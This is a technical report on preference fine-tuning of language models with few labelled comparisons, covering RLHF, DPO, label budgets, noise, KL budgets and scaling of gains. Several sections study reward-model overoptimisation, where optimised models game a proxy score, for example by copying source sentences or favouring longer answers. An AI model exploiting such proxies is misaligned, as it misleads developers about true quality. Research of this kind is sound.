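# Preference fine-tuning of language models when labelled preference data are scarce

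## Preference fine-tuning and the ways its data can shrink

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text. This makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. One stage of this, preference fine-tuning, uses judgements by a person or another model of the form "this answer is better than that one". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results on simple style tasks with 5,000 such judgements, and the approach became widely known after the release of ChatGPT. Many later methods were developed on public datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements. This report examines how well those methods work when a developer has far fewer.

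### From one comparison to a training signal

A comparison, also called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers and a labeller's choice between them. Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer briskly tells them that they'll be fine and should stop overthinking. The other, warmer answer acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick practice run, then a night's rest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this example to show how much of preference training concerns manner.

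According to *DxHF* (2025), a paper on labelling interfaces, the most common way to collect human feedback for preference fine-tuning is to have labellers pick one of two texts, and they typically have to read both in full. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for scores early on, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons proved almost as useful on synthetic tasks.

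To turn choices into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and the curly sign means "is preferred to". The function r gives each answer a hidden score, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

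Nobody observes r directly. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, estimates it from the comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where φ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights, y_w for the winning answer, y_l for the losing one, D for the dataset, and 𝔼 for the average over it. The loss falls as the winner's score pulls ahead of the loser's. The number of comparisons in D that a judge outside the trained model has labelled is the label budget, written M from here on.

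The next step trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the answers). The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues instead fixed the permitted amount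 of drift, called the KL budget K, and let β adjust. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from. Training that moves the model too far from those answers leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising term Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, but one can rearrange the solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

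$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

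This is the reward-model loss again, with the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), in place of the learned score. At the start of training π_θ and π_ref are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair has a loss of 0.69 (−log ½). If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the warm answer by 5 and lowers that of the brisk one by 5, their implicit rewards differ by 1. The predicted chance that the warm answer wins is then 73%, and the loss drops to 0.31. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order affect the weight updates most.

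### Four families of method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both stages. In the standard pipeline, the developer samples pairs of answers from the reference policy, people label them, and the reward model learns from the labels. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces new answers and the reward model scores each one with no person involved.

DPO trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, labelled by people or an outside model, without sampling new answers during training. Ideally, the answers in those comparisons come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse a public dataset instead. When the model that generated the dataset's answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch between the policy and the data.

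In self-judging, the model labels its own answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) use each externally labelled comparison to train a single model on two tasks: writing the preferred answer, and naming the better of the two answers as A or B. The current model then samples two new answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model picks the better one. The copy is given the pair in both orders to offset any position bias. Its choice becomes a pseudo-label, which the DPO loss treats like any other label. Outside judges are needed only to label the seed set of comparisons.

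Online collection gathers new labels from an outside judge during training. The current model supplies the answers, so the labels apply to what it writes now rather than what it wrote at the start. Ziegler and colleagues used human judges and retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists a variant called online AI feedback, in which another language model chooses the preferred answer.

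### Labels, prompts and sampled answers

All four families draw on three budgets, and conflating them causes much confusion. The first is the label budget M. The second is the supply of prompts, which need no labels and are often inexpensive. The third is the number of answers the model samples during training, which take computing time to generate.

The 2019 experiments show how far apart these can lie. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, and in both cases ran reinforcement learning for about two million sampled answers. That is 400 answers per human choice in the one case and 33 in the other. (Each choice was the best of four answers, so it carried somewhat more than one pairwise label.)

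In this standard form, RLHF therefore uses offline labels but online samples, because people finish labelling before reinforcement learning begins and the model generates new answers throughout it. In the usual terminology, RLHF still counts as online, even when no new human labels arrive. Winata and colleagues, for example, call a method online if it gathers examples by interaction during training. So when RLHF beats DPO on the same dataset, the advantage can't come from extra labels. It may well come from extra samples, which a developer short of labellers may still have plenty of computing time to generate.

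### Why labels stay scarce

Lee and colleagues work with two large preference datasets. One is Anthropic's human-labelled set of about 170,000 dialogues. The other is UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. UltraFeedback's labels are borrowed, meaning they are another model's judgements instead of people's. Both datasets cover general chat and instructions, so they contain little information about which of two radiology reports a radiologist would sign.

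For work like that, the developer has to buy new judgements or ask people to give them for free. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a frontier model. Data vendors are also short of people, and customers have to book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider tasks where only a small group can judge well or where a full evaluation takes too long to be practical. For one such task, planning experiments in alignment research, they had only about 300 training proposals, so prompts can be scarce too.

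There is less evidence on minority languages. Winata and colleagues mark nearly all the methods in their survey as tested in English only. This is a count of research papers, not available labellers, but it suggests that much less data has been collected in other languages too.

For ordinary chat, Lambert would start by having a frontier model label all the data. He is more cautious about tasks that depend on substantial private information, which are often the ones where expert labels are hardest to get.

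### Three ways to lose data

The number of comparisons in a dataset doesn't show how many prompts it covers. A dataset that has shrunk to 3,600 comparisons might hold 3,600 prompts with one pair each, or 100 prompts with 36 pairs each. The second arrangement is plausible because labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

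Those 36 pairs carry much less information than 36 independent comparisons, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. Lambert reports that the reward model overfitted when developers shuffled such pairs into the data as if they were independent, and that the InstructGPT team responded by averaging each prompt's pairs into one grouped update. Cutting the number of pairs per prompt is therefore usually less harmful than cutting prompts. It makes the ordering of answers less precise, but the dataset still contains the request, whereas cutting prompts removes whole subjects and kinds of request. Cutting pairs may not save much labelling effort, though, because a labeller can read the prompt once and compare several answers. Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers at a time for this reason.

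A dataset can also lose coverage while its size, M, stays the same. If every answer comes from one old model, then as training changes the new model, the labels become less informative about the answers it gives. Developers disagree about how closely the data must match the model being trained. The Tülu 3 project (2024) found that some answers should come from that model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 (both 2025), the developers took the preferred answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

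### Few labels and noisy labels

Scarce preference data are often noisy too, meaning that labellers disagree. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some of this disagreement when answers are nearly equal in quality.

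Label noise makes a small dataset effectively smaller. Suppose 70% of careful judges would prefer answer A, but one label in five is flipped by accident. The recorded preference for A falls to 62%, so its margin over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, and detecting the preference with the same confidence takes about three times as many labels.

Buying more labels does fix that problem, but not a bias that the labellers share. In the summarisation experiments, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the models would have learned the same habit from another 60,000 labels by the same people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have little noise and more bias. If that's right, replacing scarce human labels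 with plentiful model labels reduces noise, which averages out over many labels, but adds bias, which doesn't.

### Measuring robustness to fewer labels

"Works well with few labels" can mean two things. The first measure is the share of a method's gain that disappears when M falls by a factor k:

$$\text{loss}(k) = \frac{S(M)-S(M/k)}{S(M)-S_0}$$

Here S(M) is performance with M comparisons and S₀ is the performance of the reference policy. In a rough example, Ziegler and colleagues cut the data for two style tasks from 20,000 choices to 5,000, and human raters preferred the model trained on less data 48% of the time on one task and 47% on the other. The fourfold cut barely reduced performance, but the tasks were easy and the experiment did not estimate variation between training runs.

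Used alone, this measure favours methods that never gained much. For example, method A might beat the reference policy 60% of the time with 10,000 comparisons and 59% with 1,000, while method B beats it 80% and 65% of the time. Relative to the 50% of an even contest, A has lost a tenth of its gain and B has lost half, even though B is the better choice at both sizes.

The second measure is therefore how many labels one method needs to match another. In the same example, B does better with 1,000 comparisons than A does with 10,000, so A needs more than ten times as many to match B.

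Ye and Benton report similar measures to both quantities. Their ceiling is a model trained directly on an expert's scores. For a method that uses fewer expert judgements, they record how many it uses and what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and the ceiling it closes. On short-story writing with a small Qwen model, fine-tuning the grader on expert feedback closed about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. Their "expert" was a stronger language model that wrote a full critique with a score, so the ratios don't carry over to plain pairwise labels.

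Either measure also depends on what counts as a label. Developers need some judgements to choose settings and to notice when training has gone too far, and these can take up most of a small budget. In the versions where Ye and Benton steered the grader only through its prompt, they used most of the expert judgements to select graders and watch for overoptimisation. Ziegler and colleagues included validation samples and repeated labels in their totals. A comparison of methods at a given M is fair only if every method's total includes such labels.

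## How the achievable gain falls with fewer comparisons

Measuring how performance depends on M requires training many models and judging each one accurately. With human judges, the judging could easily take more labels than the training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for InstructGPT, as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. When they optimised answers against a proxy, they could use the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

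### What the 2022 experiments found

They optimised in two ways, by ordinary reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation. The KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

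Both methods produced overoptimisation, with the gold score rising at first and then falling as the divergence grew. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under best-of-n sampling with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and used a similar form, d(α − β log d), for reinforcement learning. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs at the start, and β how strongly overoptimisation drags it back down. They chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve out to n = 60,000.

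One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that beat "A sponge" on both scores. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

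The researchers also varied how many comparisons the proxies learned from. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

To test whether the proxies with little data did poorly only because they had too few training steps, Gao and colleagues ran four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which matches the number of steps in one pass over 8,000. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score after optimisation did not change, so repeating the data did not substitute for new labels.

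Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but they followed no comparably clean pattern with the size of the dataset. A developer could therefore conclude that fewer labels are worse, and that very few are close to useless, but could not estimate how much gain would be lost by cutting the labels tenfold.

### A model of choosing among labelled answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rate in a simple setting. There are many possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A judge compares M pairs of answers, which are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt that will come later. The prompt then makes each answer admissible with probability p, and the policy must choose one admissible answer.

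A reference policy that knows nothing about rewards earns μ on average. The gain Δ is whatever a policy earns beyond that by using the labels, while its average KL divergence from the reference policy stays within K. The main result is a ceiling on this gain:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The ceiling depends only on the smaller of the two quantities inside the minimum, so more labels can't raise it when the KL budget K is the smaller, and a larger K can't raise it when the labels are the constraint.

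Literally, p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, but Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. At p = 0.01, only one labelled answer in a hundred is useful for a given prompt, so 300,000 comparisons set the same ceiling as 3,000 would at p = 1.

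The proof has one part for each term in the minimum. Take K first, and suppose that the policy knows every reward exactly. Under the reference policy, the choice has nothing to do with reward, so the reward of the chosen answer behaves like a single Gaussian draw. To do better, the policy has to make high draws more probable than the reference policy does, which uses up KL divergence. A standard inequality limits how much any average can rise for a given divergence. For every positive number t,

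$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

As t increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains the square-root growth early in the 2022 curves.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing. The gain is therefore at most the expected amount by which the best labelled, admissible answer beats μ, counting that amount as zero if no such answer does. On average, at most 2pM answers are both labelled and admissible.

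What remains is to bound the best of that many Gaussian draws. Write Z for the lead. The average of e^{tZ} is no larger than the sum of the averages for the separate candidates, plus 1 for the zero option, which comes to at most (1 + 2pM)e^{t²σ²/2}. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier inequality with log(1+2pM) in place of K, so the same minimisation completes the proof. The logarithm appears because the Gaussian has thin tails. Going from a thousand draws to two thousand usually improves the best draw only slightly.

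The argument holds whether or not the labels are noisy, because it already assumes that the policy knows the exact reward of every labelled answer. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to the ceiling if the judge compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, which takes all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking of the group. Because the group has about √(2M) answers rather than 2M, the logarithm is roughly half as large, and for large budgets the achievable gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. With noisy labels, each answer's share of wins replaces the exact ranking, and the gain still grows in the same way once M is large enough.

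### What a cut in M does to the ceiling

If K is large enough not to bind, the ceiling depends only on p and M:

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling at p = 1 | Ceiling at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.17σ |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 3.58σ |
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 2.87σ |
| 300 | 3.58σ | 1.97σ |

If every label is relevant to every prompt, cutting M from 300,000 to 3,000 lowers the ceiling by 19%, from 5.16σ to 4.17σ. If one labelled answer in a hundred is relevant, the same cut lowers it by 31%, from 4.17σ to 2.87σ, and the next tenfold cut removes about 31% of what remains. Performance therefore depends little on the number of labels only if labels transfer well between prompts. For a developer whose 3,000 comparisons cover many unrelated subjects, the right-hand column is probably the better guide.

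These figures are upper bounds. The real gain could be only 1σ when the bound is 4.17σ, and a real method could lose far more than 19% when its data shrink. The KL budget K must also be extremely large to avoid limiting the gain further. For a gain of 5.16σ to be possible, K would have to be 13.3 nats, equivalent to best-of-n sampling with about 1.6 million answers per prompt.

The bound is also less strict for real systems than "ceiling" implies. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so a label on one answer gives no evidence about any other. Real reward models learn features such as accuracy or tone and apply them to unlabelled answers. The theory represents this generalisation only through p, which nobody has measured for a real dataset and model. The theory's useful prediction is the shape of the curve, with gains growing like √log M.

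### Testing the shape with a simulated judge

Aouad and colleagues tested that prediction with a larger version of the 2022 set-up. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and had a fixed reference model write 600 answers to each. Pairing these answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons.

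For each proxy, they ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold gain at any N. They did the same with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to approximate the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

With clean labels and the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M fits the best-of-N peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit using √M and 0.571 for one using M. For the larger proxies, the √log M curve has R² values of 0.989 and 0.972, and tilting barely changes any of these values. If gains grew in proportion to the number of labels, M, or to its square root, these experiments would have shown it.

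Telling √log M from log M is much harder. On the smallest proxy with clean labels, log M scores 0.990, and a paired test shows no difference between it and √log M. In the noisy condition, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. With these labels, log M is marginally ahead for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-N) and marginally behind for the 1.7-billion one (0.957 against 0.963). Clean labels and larger proxies favour the square root, but by small margins. Small margins are expected because log M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000, and over that range √log M departs from a straight line in log M by about 4% of its total rise.

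The choice of curve hardly matters for planning, because each tenfold increase in labels gives a roughly similar improvement under either one. It matters more for the theory, because the square root distinguishes the Gaussian argument from a general claim of diminishing returns. The square root is also the part of the argument that the data support least firmly. The fitted curves have a free intercept and slope, so they test neither the height of the ceiling nor the value of p. On all four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values rather than Gaussian.

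The new results also cast doubt on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons as a general rule. Judging by the even spacing of the ten training sizes on the √log M scale, two or three of the smallest proxy's datasets had about 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the close fit of 0.992 makes a flat stretch there unlikely. Newer base models may need fewer examples to learn what a preference is. The judges, prompts and number of pairs per prompt also differed between the two experiments, so the cause is hard to isolate.

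The measured curve shows the gain available to someone who already knows when to stop, so it makes small datasets look more useful than they are in practice. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using gold scores on 128 × 8,192 answers, just over a million in all. A developer with 600 labels doesn't have those scores and will stop too early or too late.

### Why fewer labels call for a smaller KL budget

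The ceiling implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). A policy held below that level does not get the full benefit of the labels, while further divergence above it does not raise the ceiling. At p = 0.01, the point where the two limits meet falls from 8.7 nats with 300,000 comparisons to 4.1 nats with 3,000. In best-of-n sampling, this is equivalent to reducing n from roughly 16,000 answers to about 165.

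The theory alone explains why the gain should level off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, and optimising that as hard as possible does not reduce the gain. Overoptimisation requires a proxy whose errors lead selection to favour outputs with lower gold reward, and Gao and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

One source of error in the proxy score is random noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, both Gaussian with equal variance. Then on average half of any lead in proxy score comes from the error, so the gold score still rises, but half as fast as the proxy score. The gold score falls only if the proxy overrates answers more as they become more extreme. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and hard optimisation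 will then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that small datasets encourage this sort of shortcut. It trained preference models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using users' votes as labels. Very early in training, the models predicted the winner 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer then grew slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about level. A proxy built from a few thousand comparisons has therefore probably learned that longer answers tend to win, but few of the exceptions.

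An invented example shows what happens if the developer cuts the labels and leaves the KL budget alone. Take the 2022 formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold gain peaks at 1.25, when the divergence is 6.25 nats. Now suppose that a smaller dataset doubles β to 0.4. The peak drops to 0.625 and moves to about 1.6 nats. If training continues to the old 6.25 nats, the gain is exactly zero. Stopping in the right place would have kept half the original benefit, and stopping in the old place loses all of it. (The true change in β with data size is the very thing Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly, so the doubling is only for illustration.)

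In their reinforcement-learning runs, penalising KL divergence affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early, preventing the worst of the fall without raising the peak, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with a quarter of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which reduced performance considerably. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough when they trained five reward models from different random seeds and either used the lowest of the five scores or marked down answers on which the models disagreed. These ensembles also helped across the training-set sizes they tested. The KL budget therefore has to be smaller or larger depending partly on how the developer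 uses the labels, as well as on how many there are.

The rule K ~ log(pM) can't be used to set K directly, because p is unknown and the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of improvement under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Coste and colleagues plotted reinforcement-learning runs out to a divergence of 150, compared with 8.4 for their best-of-n experiments. The rule still indicates that training should stop sooner when there are fewer labels, and some labels should be held back to determine when to stop. Training directly on comparisons doesn't remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model.

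### Fewer pairs or fewer prompts

In the 2026 experiment, the number of prompts and the number of training steps both changed with M. The researchers kept 300 comparisons per prompt and shrank the dataset by dropping prompts, so the set with 600 comparisons covered only two. A proxy trained on answers to two prompts might do badly on 128 others however many comparisons it learned from. Each weight update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the proxy received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. The four-pass control from 2022 makes a shortage of steps a less likely explanation in general, but it doesn't cover a case as extreme as one update.

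*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared adding questions with adding solutions per question in reward-model training data for a mathematics task. One series of datasets kept all 11,000 questions and varied the number of sampled solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both give about 55,000 examples. At equal size, the datasets with more questions consistently produced the better reward model, and the gap was larger when the model chose among 64 answers than when it chose among 4.

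Their labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not whether a person preferred it, and variety may matter more in mathematics than in matters of style. Still, the result fits the expectation that losing pairs does less harm than losing prompts, and it suggests that the 2026 curve overstates the harm for a developer who can choose what to cut. The theory cannot express this difference, because it counts pairs and accounts for prompts only through p. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar conclusion mathematically for the answers sampled during training. It finds that if every sample takes the same compute, a fixed amount of compute should go to more prompts before more answers to each.

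How the pairs are constructed also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares ordinary pairs with pairs that match the best of N sampled answers with either a random one or the worst one. With N = 16, a reward model learned as much from 2,048 of these pairs as from 8,192 ordinary ones. However, finding the best of 16 answers by pairwise judgements takes at least 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would require over 30,000. The method therefore saves labelling work only when a judge can pick the best of a batch much faster than that, or when an inexpensive automatic scorer picks it.

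All these datasets were complete before optimisation began, as the theorem assumes. Collecting labels in rounds changes the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation lessens with each round, but the improvement levels off after about three rounds.

### From simulated judges to people and trained policies

The 2026 experiment involved no policy training. Best-of-N and tilting both select among answers the reference model has written, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. The 2022 experiments included reinforcement learning, and more data helped there too, but they yielded no formula for how much.

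Prompts and sampled answers are easy to obtain, so a developer with few labels could use more of them in the reinforcement-learning stage. This helps only up to a point, because they add no information about preferences beyond what the reward model has already learned. When Hou and colleagues ran this stage on more than 200,000 prompts, the learned reward rose steadily to the end, but benchmark performance improved mostly early on and then levelled off. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but going from eight to sixteen added much less. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected prompts went from 10% to 20% or 50%.

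The other gap is between a simulated judge and people. A gold reward model applies one fixed set of preferences, and even its noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas people disagree for reasons that no formula captures. As Wang and colleagues increased their forum data to 15 million pairs, loss fell steadily on tests where one answer contained a planted flaw. With a large enough model, it also fell on tests with a checkable answer. On tests of subjective preference, it soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. They suspect this was because their models came to favour shorter answers while some of the judges preferred long ones. Evidently, more labels from one population don't always bring a model closer to the preferences of another.

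They also fine-tuned reward models on three existing preference datasets, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The reward models built from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model agreed with Chatbot Arena users 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2% of the time, respectively, after a correction for style. The largest dataset has more than a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, and it came with about three more percentage points of agreement. The datasets also differ in source and in labelling care (trained annotators produced the smallest), so this isn't a controlled test of dataset size. Still, the results fit slow, roughly logarithmic returns better than anything steeper.

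Starting from the forum-trained model instead made the most difference when labels were fewest. At 72 billion parameters, it raised accuracy at judging code from 60.8% to 69.3% with 7,000 pairs, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% with 800,000 pairs. The forum votes are also preference labels, and there are 15 million of them, but nobody had to commission them. For a developer with a few thousand comparisons on a subject that people also discuss and vote on in public, a better starting model may help more than another ten thousand labels.

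## The case for training a separate reward model

One view is that scarce preference labels are most useful for training a reward model. It is usually easier to recognise a good summary than to write one, so a model should need fewer examples to learn to score answers than to learn to produce them. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without more labels.

### Why a reward model shouldn't help

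*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with an objection to training a separate reward model. A reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and the answers that the language model samples afterwards add no new human judgements. Training directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well.

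Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the language model can through its implicit reward, and that training finds the true optimum in both cases. The reward model and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they arrive at the same rewards. Reinforcement learning on those rewards provably leads to the policy that DPO would have found directly. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the language model can represent the ideal policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poor their coverage.

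Their experiments gave different results. They used about 93,000 human comparisons to train Pythia language models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the language model, with one linear layer added, and learned from the same comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pseudo-labelled pair.

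With GPT-4o as the judge, DPO on these new pairs reached a clearly higher win rate than DPO on the original human-labelled pairs, using the same settings and number of training steps. Because both runs used DPO, the difference must come from the reward model and the fresh answers rather than from an advantage of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A round of training on new pairs also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO, without adding any human labels.

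### Ruling out other explanations

Answers from the current model may be better to learn from, as researchers at Google DeepMind concluded in 2024. Swamy and colleagues reply that this does not explain the mechanism, because the pseudo-labels on those answers come from a reward model trained only on the old data.

Part of the gap may arise because offline DPO fails to keep the model close to the reference policy. But both runs in the comparison used the same form of regularisation, and earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.

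Adding pseudo-labelled answers for prompts from another dataset nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. If extra samples made a good policy easier to find, the larger set should have helped further. For a developer with few labels but many prompts, this suggests that scoring new answers stops helping well before the prompts run out.

The human comparisons covered answers from many different models, and reward models might be better than policies at using such varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, with answers from a single model and labels from GPT-4o. On this dataset, training on new pairs from the starting model only matched ordinary DPO. However, a round of this training after DPO still improved results, which the explanation doesn't predict.

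The remaining possible explanation was that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Consistent with this, a separate reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at picking the best of N answers. But it was also better at predicting held-out human comparisons of the kind it had trained on, so something other than generalisation to unfamiliar answers must have caused the difference.

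### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the rule for scoring summaries is fairly simple, the reward model can learn it from the available comparisons. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple scoring rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

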